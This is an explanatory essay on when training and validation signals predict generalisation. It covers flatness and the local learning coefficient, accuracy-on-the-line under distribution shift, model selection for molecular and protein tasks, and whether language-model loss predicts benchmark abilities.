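Later measures of flatness avoid this problem by accounting for the size of the weights. For example, multiplying the curvature with respect to a by a² gives b² × a² = 1 in both versions. Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, which applies this idea to a whole layer, and found that it correlated well with a small gap between training and test performance.

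Mason-Williams and colleagues found that sharpness is hard to interpret even with relative flatness and another measure designed to withstand rescaling. In one experiment, small networks separated two classes of points on concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together produced sharper minima, although every network classified all the test points correctly. Assigning random labels to some of the points also produced sharper minima, but test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can therefore reflect either memorisation or a task that requires a precise boundary.

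They also trained image classifiers from the same starting weights with and without regularisation, such as weight decay or random changes to the images. The regularised networks often had sharper minima and generalised better. Even sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima, sometimes produced this result. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter minima correlated with smaller gaps between training and test performance. Flatness may therefore be useful for comparing runs of the same training method, but these results give little reason to rely on it for comparing different methods.

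### The local learning coefficient

Second derivatives also miss some differences in shape. A loss of w⁴ is much flatter near zero than w², but it still rises. Its second derivative at zero is 0, so the Hessian there cannot distinguish it from a loss that doesn't depend on w. The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, can distinguish the two.

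Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly. A few losses with a single weight show how it works:

| Loss near the minimum | Width of the region with loss below ε | Coefficient |
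|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| No dependence on w | Constant | 0 |

The coefficient measures how fast the valley's width shrinks rather than the width itself, so multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley narrower but doesn't change the coefficient. If the loss is quadratic in d independent directions, the coefficient is d/2, so it resembles a count of the weights in use. A lower value means a simpler solution. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the coefficient either, and it is 1/2 for both versions of the a × b × x network.

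Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues used a sampling method developed by Lau and colleagues:

1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Take many small steps, each combining a move downhill on a batch of data, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited.
4. Calculate

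λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − starting loss)

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss, compared with the noise, affects the steps. If many nearby weights have a low loss, the noise raises the average only a little and the estimate is low. For a quadratic loss with one weight, leaving aside the pull, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives exactly 1/2.

The estimate is sensitive to the step size and the strength of the pull, and poor choices can make it diverge. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, but researchers estimate it throughout training, when the network is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values away from a minimum with a strong enough pull, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

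### How a simpler solution can win with a higher loss

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same function. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The region of weight space with the lowest free energy ends up with the most probability. For a region around a minimum with loss L and coefficient λ, Watanabe's formula is approximately

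F = nL + λ ln n

The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.105 and a coefficient of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,142 | 1,461 | A |
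| 91,400 | 9,711 | 9,711 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 105,138 | 100,691 | B |

The odds switch from favouring A to favouring B when 0.005n = 40 ln n, or n / ln n = 8,000, which gives n ≈ 91,400. The change is abrupt. If we ignore smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 550 to 1 in favour of A at 90,000 examples and about 15 million to 1 in favour of B at 95,000.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this argument to explain how a network could learn a shortcut even when its training data contain examples that rule it out. A could be a simple rule that fails on rare cases, and B the intended rule. If those cases were half as common, the difference in loss would be half as large, and B would not overtake A until about 195,000 examples. The 0.005-nat difference in this example is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured in their small language model,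 so a comparison of two runs could easily miss it.

### Stages in two small transformers

The formula suggests that a network may develop by moving between solutions of different complexity. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these moves by estimating the coefficient at many checkpoints. They placed a boundary wherever the smoothed curve of these estimates levelled off, then checked whether the network's behaviour or structure had changed between boundaries.

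They first studied a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The method divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Begins to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Develops attention heads that look at the previous token |
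| 8,500–17,000 | Completes an induction circuit and makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction circuit continues a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. For example, if the name "Dursley" has appeared once and its first token appears again, the circuit raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. One attention head records which token came before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this record to find what followed the earlier occurrence. The two heads began working together during the second stage, before any effect on the model's output was measurable.

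Ablation supported another boundary, the one between the first and second stages. Removing token position information barely changed the validation loss during the first stage, but raised it from the second stage onwards. The first four stages also appeared in all five training runs with different seeds.

The second network, which had about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict an average. By step 40,000, it had learned to infer the rule from them. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, its predictions continued to improve on typical (in-distribution) inputs but got worse on unusually large (out-of-distribution) ones. Over the same stages, many weights in its final layers fell to zero and the coefficient also fell. Hoogland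 and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

Two of this network's four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, but the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one. From about step 20,000, for example, these measures fell while the coefficient was still rising. The researchers did not make this comparison for the language model. The comparison also favours the coefficient, because the researchers had used it to define the boundaries.

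The match between stages and structural changes is suggestive but not conclusive, because Hoogland and colleagues chose different measurements for each network and looked for changes within stages they had already identified. The number of stages also depends on how much they smooth the curve and what they count as level. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, their method can be used without knowing the finished circuit. It can show that something has changed, but finding out what changed takes a separate investigation.

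### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes how probabilities change as the number of examples grows. Gradient descent follows a single path through weight space, often using the same examples many times, and does not necessarily end where the probability is highest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who support the theory, acknowledge this difference and rely on the hypothesis that later steps of gradient descent resemble Bayesian inference with more data.

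Some experiments fit the hypothesis. In work by Carroll and colleagues, cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, transformers learning linear rules from examples first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The formula would predict this shift if the memorising solution had a lower loss. Chen and colleagues found that small autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their inputs, changed abruptly from one encoding to another under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

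The standard account describes moves to more complex solutions, so it does not easily explain why the coefficient fell during one stage of the language model's training and two stages of the regression network's. The formula allows a fall if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. Grokking raises a similar difficulty. If the general circuit is simpler and fits the training data equally well, the formula gives it lower free energy from the start, yet Nanda and colleagues' network relied on memorisation for thousands of epochs. The solution a network learns seems to depend on what gradient descent can reach quickly as well as on which solution has the lowest free energy.

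Even if the hypothesis is correct, a low coefficient does not indicate that a network has learned the intended rule. The shortcut has the lower coefficient in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument, but in Carroll and colleagues' experiment the solution that generalised had the lower coefficient.

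## When validation results carry over to different data

McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had almost the same validation accuracy, but developers often choose between models that differ much more in design, size and quality. These developers need to know whether the model that does best on validation data also does best on data from a different source.

The claim that validation results carry over to different data can mean either that we can compute a model's out-of-distribution performance from its validation performance, or that models keep the same ranking. Suppose accuracy on the new data always equals 150% minus validation accuracy, so that a model with 80% validation accuracy gets 70% on the new data and one with 90% gets 60%. We could then compute the new accuracy exactly, but the best model on the validation data would be the worst on the new data. If instead the ranking stays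 the same but the size of the drop is unknown, a developer can choose the best model without knowing whether it is good enough to use.

### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence for both claims comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source and on data from a different source. Before plotting one against the other, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹. It converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise bunch together. On many datasets, the models then lay close to a straight line:

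Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + constant

For example, with a slope of 0.7 and a constant of zero, a model with 90% validation accuracy would score about 82% on the new data, and one with 99% would score about 95%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy on the new data that the line explains.

| Training source | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
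| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection process | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
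| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at other locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at other locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on the original data. On CIFAR-10, models of different sizes, models whose training was stopped early and models trained on as little as 1% of the data all followed the same linear relationship between the two accuracies.

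Even a very good fit leaves some scatter. If R² is 0.98 and the rescaled accuracies on the new data have a standard deviation of 0.6, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.085, or about 1.5 percentage points for a model that scores 90%. That is too much scatter for the fit to rank models as closely matched as those in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. The fits also use accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about what cross-entropy would predict.

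### Why a line appears and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of the data. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The two classes are centred at μ and −μ, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its rescaled accuracy is θ·μ / (σ|θ|), which is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary in units of σ.

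The new source multiplies the class centre by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. The same calculation then gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is usually tiny, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, then at least 95% of the time this term is below 0.14 in 100 dimensions and below 0.005 in 100,000.

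The argument fails if the shift depends on the models, for example because an adversary chose Δ after seeing them. It also fails if the noise changes shape. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with a distance of 1 and noise of 0.5, and another on a feature with a distance of 4 and noise of 2. Both have a rescaled accuracy of 2, or 98%. If the new source adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 81% and the second's to 96%.

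Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added equal, independent noise to every pixel value, R² was 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

The theory does not explain every exception. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models are trained to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested on images from another hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% validation accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the link between validation accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital.

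Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed the same line relating validation accuracy to accuracy on new data as models trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a different line for the wildlife cameras. A developer comparing the two kinds of model may therefore need a separate line for each, and the model with the higher validation accuracy may not be the better one on new data.

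### What the benchmarks leave out or average away

A shortcut should also break the line, because the new source changes a feature that the models rely on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks don't test for harmful shortcuts, although many researchers have taken the strong correlations as evidence that such shortcuts are rare. They derived conditions under which a change of source reveals whether models rely on a shortcut, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still had the line, which suggests that those benchmarks are unsuitable for detecting shortcuts.

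*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, illustrates the problem using X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose images contain the same clue, but could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A strong correlation between models' results at two such hospitals would be real, but would not be evidence about untreated patients. The example does not show how often models meet such cases in use.

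Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures inside the existing benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same source and measure their validation accuracy.
2. Record which examples from the new source each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of those examples on which higher validation accuracy goes with lower accuracy.
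4. Check the subset on models that played no part in the search.

In one task, models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The correlation between their validation accuracy and their accuracy on images from a new source was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

The two figures can both be true because results on the remaining images can reverse the overall ranking. Suppose model A scores 70% on the subset and 30% on the rest, while model B scores 66% and 80%. If the subset contains 77% of the images, B scores 69% overall and A scores 61%, even though A does better on the subset that makes up most of the data.

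These subsets varied widely in size. The largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower contained half of the examples in a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of those in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

The researchers searched for negative correlations, so finding some is not surprising in itself, but their checks make the result more convincing. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. For the X-rays, the reversal also remained, though its strength changed, when the researchers searched with one family of network designs and checked with another.

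It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones, a difference too small to identify the affected patients in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues also made their general claim more cautious before publication, changing a statement that averaging "often" produces the positive correlation to one that it "can" do so.

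### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy when developers have inputs from the new source but no correct answers for them. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold and uses the share of new examples above it as the estimate. Another method uses how often different models give the same answer. A third, COTT, compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the validation data.

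*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank agreement between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows results for three of the more successful methods, and the last column counts how many of the ten had a rank agreement above 0.7.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
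|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |

The methods worked best on artificial corruptions, which earlier researchers had used most often to test them. They did worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Models therefore tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence, which causes errors in any method that relies on confidence.

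Yu and colleagues checked whether small groups are hard in general by applying five of the methods to each object category in PACS separately. Average rank agreement was between 0.64 and 0.79, so shortcuts probably explain much of the failure. Sampling error may also explain some of it, because the group of blond men has only 180 test images and a measured accuracy can therefore have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

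### Choosing models for biological data

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested directly whether selecting by validation loss gives the right model. They trained 48 configurations of a simple feed-forward network, varying the width, depth, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They repeated this 20 or 30 times per task with new configurations and seeds. For each set of 48, they measured how closely the ranking by validation loss matched the ranking by deployment loss, the mean squared error on data that stand in for real use.

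On tasks predicting molecules' permeability and lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), rank agreement was between 0.44 and 0.77. Some of these tests split the data at random, and others used deployment molecules with chemical cores that were absent from training. Nagarsekar and colleagues designed one lipophilicity test to make validation fail, by drawing the validation molecules from the training source and choosing only deployment molecules with new cores. Rank agreement in that test was still 0.72.

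It was much lower on the other tasks: 0.19 for the response of cancer cells to drugs absent from training, 0.01 for variants of the enzyme amylase with mutations at different positions from those in training, and −0.10 for variants of the hydrophobic core (the interior) of proteins.

The hydrophobic-core task shows that a change in data source can change which model is best. Its training and validation data contain only variants that function relatively poorly, and every deployment variant functions better than all of them, so the networks have to extrapolate. The best network for deployment was typically four times as wide as the one with the lowest validation loss, and had about twice the learning rate and less dropout. This difference would not have been found by adding more validation data from the same range.

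Harder data do not necessarily change how networks rank. The researchers also tested this by moving the examples in the drug data that were difficult for all the networks into the deployment set. They expected this to make validation fail, but rank agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two replications. The difficult examples raised every network's loss by a similar amount, and the easier validation set gave a less noisy ranking.

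When the researchers gradually increased the difference between training and deployment molecules, rank agreement also declined only moderately, from 0.74 to 0.64 for lipophilicity and from 0.52 to 0.40 for permeability. Agreement for permeability was 0.52 even without a shift, so factors other than the shift, such as sampling noise, must account for some of the disagreement.

### Why flatness and activity did not help

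Nagarsekar and colleagues had expected properties of the trained network to become more useful as validation became less reliable. They tried choosing the flattest network, the one whose training loss had the lowest curvature in its steepest direction. They also tried choosing the network with the lowest activity score, roughly the average squared activity of its neurons on training examples.

The activity score is motivated by a mathematical link between neuron activity and the curvature of the loss. If a network's last layer calculates w·a from neuron activities a, and the loss is half the squared error, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to w are averages of the products aᵢaⱼ. Large activities therefore mean high curvature in the last layer. The researchers proved upper and lower limits on this curvature, but such limits don't necessarily show which of two networks has the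 higher curvature. If one network's curvature lies between 1 and 10 and another's between 2 and 20, either could be higher. The score also averages over all the layers and divides by their width, which the proof does not cover.

The table gives the median deployment loss of the network each method selected, after the researchers removed networks in which most neurons were inactive. Losses are comparable only within a row.

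| Task | Rank agreement | Lowest validation loss | Lowest activity | Flattest | Random choice | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new cores | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Unseen drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic core | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

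Neither alternative was reliably better than validation loss. The activity score appeared to do better on amylase, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding a network's rank on the activity score to its rank on validation loss slightly improved the choice of network on the lipophilicity task, but worsened it on the hydrophobic core, where selection by validation loss most needed improvement.

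One reason is that these measures are supposed to track the generalisation gap, the difference between deployment loss and training loss. A developer wants the lowest deployment loss, which also depends on the training loss. A network with a training loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20 has a smaller gap than one with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, but its deployment loss is higher (0.50 against 0.40). On the molecular tasks, a lower activity score was associated with a smaller gap after the researchers controlled for network size and learning rate (correlations of 0.16 to 0.35), but this was not enough to improve the choice of network.

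The relationship can also reverse. On the hydrophobic core, networks with higher activity and curvature tended to have smaller gaps. Among networks of one size, those with sharper minima tended to have lower deployment loss (a correlation of −0.76), so a rule that chose the flattest network favoured higher deployment loss. For lipophilicity, the same comparison found almost no relationship (−0.05).

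On the hydrophobic core, the crude rule of choosing the network with the fewest weights did better than validation, with a median loss of 22.1. This was probably luck, since the best networks were wide and the rule in effect picked the other settings at random.

### How a score came to favour collapsed networks

Before the researchers removed inactive networks, the networks chosen by the activity score had a lower deployment loss on amylase than those chosen by validation. This was true in all 20 replications, and the median difference was 1.39. However, a median of 99.8% of the neurons in the networks chosen by the score gave zero for every training example tested, and these networks predicted almost the same value for every variant.

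The networks used neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. Training can push a neuron into a state where it outputs zero for every example, after which it usually stops learning. A network of such neurons has almost no activity, so it gets an excellent activity score. Its curvature is also as low as possible, because only the constant added to the final output still affects the predictions.

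On this task, always predicting the training average gave a deployment loss of about 1.15, compared with 2.54 for the network with the lowest validation loss. But a constant prediction is useless for finding the best enzyme, because it gives every variant the same rank.

Nagarsekar and colleagues then excluded collapsed networks, meaning those that made constant predictions or had more than half of their neurons inactive. They set this rule after seeing the result, so they present it as a diagnostic. The rule left a median of only 11 of the 48 networks on amylase, and the advantage of the activity score fell to 0.36, which was not statistically significant. The rank agreement of 0.01 also comes from these reduced sets. It was −0.75 with all the networks included, because the collapsed networks did badly on validation data and well on deployment data.

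The study used small networks with fixed descriptions of molecules and proteins, and the networks' errors on the molecular tasks were well above the lowest published errors. Large pretrained models might behave differently.

### When validation is a sound way to choose

Validation loss is a reasonable way to choose a model for new data if the data preserve the regularities the candidates rely on and do not require them to extrapolate. The candidates' scores must also differ by more than noise. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and tested them on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as shape and colour. Almost every model was perfect on in-distribution data, so those scores barely distinguished them, but accuracy fell as the new combinations became less similar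 to those in training. Selection measures designed for such combinations still did no better than ordinary validation.

The validation data must include enough examples of the cases that matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts, choosing their settings by validation accuracy averaged over groups. This criterion picked the best setting on a simple dataset of squares but a worse one on CelebA. When a group has only a couple of validation examples, a model can get them right by chance, and a long search is likely to select such a model.

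Wrong training labels can also make models with higher validation accuracy less accurate on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to classify coloured digits and could use colour as a shortcut. Their accuracy on validation data and on new data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite images when the models fitted every wrong label, but not when training stopped earlier.

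A developer can use a modest number of labelled examples from the new source to test whether the models rank in the same order there. Suppose two models score 80% and 85% on the new source, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the examples. With 400 labelled examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the developer would usually detect a 5-point gap. Detecting a half-point gap would take roughly a hundred times as many examples.

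## When a language model's loss predicts its abilities

Developers use benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions or programming problems, to measure a language model's abilities. Benchmarks are of little use for small or half-trained models, which guess on most questions. Validation loss can be measured from the start of training and usually falls steadily. If models with equal loss also have equal abilities, developers can compare designs by loss long before benchmark scores become informative.

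### One curve for models of many sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made an early case that a language model's loss predicts its abilities. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For three of the models, they saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each checkpoint's scores against its training loss, which is close to validation loss when a model sees most of its text only once.

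On each benchmark, the checkpoints of all three models lay on the same curve of score against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if both had reached the same loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.95 and −1.00 on ten of the benchmarks. It was weaker on MMLU (−0.80) and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval (−0.83).

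On MMLU, C-Eval and two sets of mathematical word problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. A developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen no relationship between loss and score, and could not have predicted the improvement.

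The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and that tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 700 nats on a passage of 1,000 bytes. If one tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the models' losses are 2.8 and 3.5 nats per token, although they predict the passage equally well. Researchers avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which gives both models about 1.01 bits per byte.

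In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that a single curve related validation loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks, across every model size and training method they tested. To compare ways of using limited data, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Some models saw the text once, some saw it many times, and some also saw paraphrases written by another language model.

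The researchers conclude that validation loss is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that nothing else about a run would improve the prediction. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because all the models used the OLMo 3 design and all the fresh text came from one collection, Dolma-3. The paraphrases were of the same documents, and every validation loss was measured on one set of held-out Dolma-3 documents. For benchmarks that were too hard for small models, such as mathematics and programming, the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, so they were using one loss to predict another.

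Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the perplexity-capability correspondence. They cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models pretrained on the same data had equal abilities when their loss was equal, even if they differed in size, architecture, tokeniser or training settings. This may be because models trained on the same text learn roughly the same things in the same order, as in Michaud and colleagues' account of discrete skills. The loss would then indicate how much of that sequence a model had learned. Different data could change the order, so two models with equal loss might have learned different things.

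Even with fixed data, comparing designs by loss requires careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on models of several sizes. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen combinations per size were too few to reliably estimate how loss falls as models grow, but 256 were enough. A design with a higher loss in a small experiment may therefore just be less well tuned.

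### Irregular curves and reversed comparisons

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Du and colleagues' MMLU results would probably fail this test because they stayed flat and then rose, even though models of different sizes followed the same curve. The 39% figure therefore measures how often developers could extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones, not how often models with equal loss had different scores.

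Some of the irregularity also comes from the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiment but followed a clean trend in a second experiment, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second experiment showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

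Using loss to compare pretraining data creates a more serious problem. Developers need to test all the models on the same validation text, but that text will resemble some of the training collections more than others. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They measured each model's loss on both C4 and text in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training data appeared to give better benchmark scores at the same loss.

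| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on programming text |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | RedPajama | C4 |

The models and their benchmark scores are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the loss measurements. RedPajama includes code, which C4 mostly filters out. Training on code lowers a model's loss on programming text but may do little to improve its answers to questions in English. A RedPajama model may therefore look worse at English when compared with a C4 model that has the same loss on programming text than when compared with one that has the same loss on web text.

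### Choosing the validation text

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an 80-billion-parameter language model, describes a case in which loss on held-out training documents was a poor guide. The developers trained smaller models with various learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text processed per weight update), then used the validation losses to predict the best settings for larger runs.

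They tested the prediction with a run on 2 trillion tokens. If the predicted batch size was close to the best one, halving it and recalculating the learning rate should not have improved the benchmark scores. But the average score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%. The smaller batch was significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on 48. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce about three significant differences.

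The developers then ranked models by their loss on several kinds of text and compared each ranking with the models' average benchmark scores:

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

An agreement score of this kind is usually the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings. Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D by loss and B, A, D, C by benchmark score. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs, so the score is 67%. Unrelated rankings agree on 50% of pairs on average, so a score of 42% would mean that held-out loss did no better than chance. If the figure is instead a rank correlation of 0.42, held-out loss was moderately correlated with benchmark scores, but much less strongly than the selected texts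 were.

If the ranked models shared the same training data, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models trained on the same data have equal ability when their losses are equal. Random variation in the benchmark scores could lower the agreement among closely matched models. The same variation would also have lowered the agreement for the other texts, but the developers had selected those texts. For example, they chose the code datasets because losses on them agreed with programming benchmarks, so the 94% partly reflects the selection.

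Picking the best of many validation sets can produce a high agreement score by chance. Suppose a developer ranks ten models and tries 100 validation sets that have nothing to do with the benchmarks. The agreement scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the sets are independent, the highest score should be about 80%.

A model's loss on validation text chosen to match benchmarks may fall because the model has become familiar with the style of the questions. The loss also does not measure abilities that the benchmarks leave out. Developers can reduce the risk of mistaking familiarity for ability by checking whether loss on the text predicts performance for new models and on benchmarks not used to choose it.

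Yandex found no single best validation set, so it averaged the predictions from several of the strongest. This raised the predicted learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082. In another set of 2-trillion-token runs, the settings chosen for the final model raised the average benchmark score from 68.6%, with older settings, to 69.1%. Mathematics scores rose by about three points, but programming scores fell by about one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the validation text, because the older settings did not come from the original prediction.

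In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote new validation text instead of selecting existing text. A language model extracted the concepts and reasoning patterns needed for questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers then searched a large web collection for related passages, removed irrelevant ones, and had a language model rewrite the rest as varied explanations, problems and solutions. This produced about 86,000 texts in six subject areas.

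The researchers tested whether the SuperValid loss remained useful when the training data changed. They trained a model on 1 trillion tokens with a small share of synthetic text, then on another trillion with a larger share. For each half, they fitted a curve relating loss to benchmark scores. With ordinary validation loss, there was a large gap between the two curves at the switch, so the same loss corresponded to different scores before and after it. With the SuperValid loss, the relationship stayed nearly the same.

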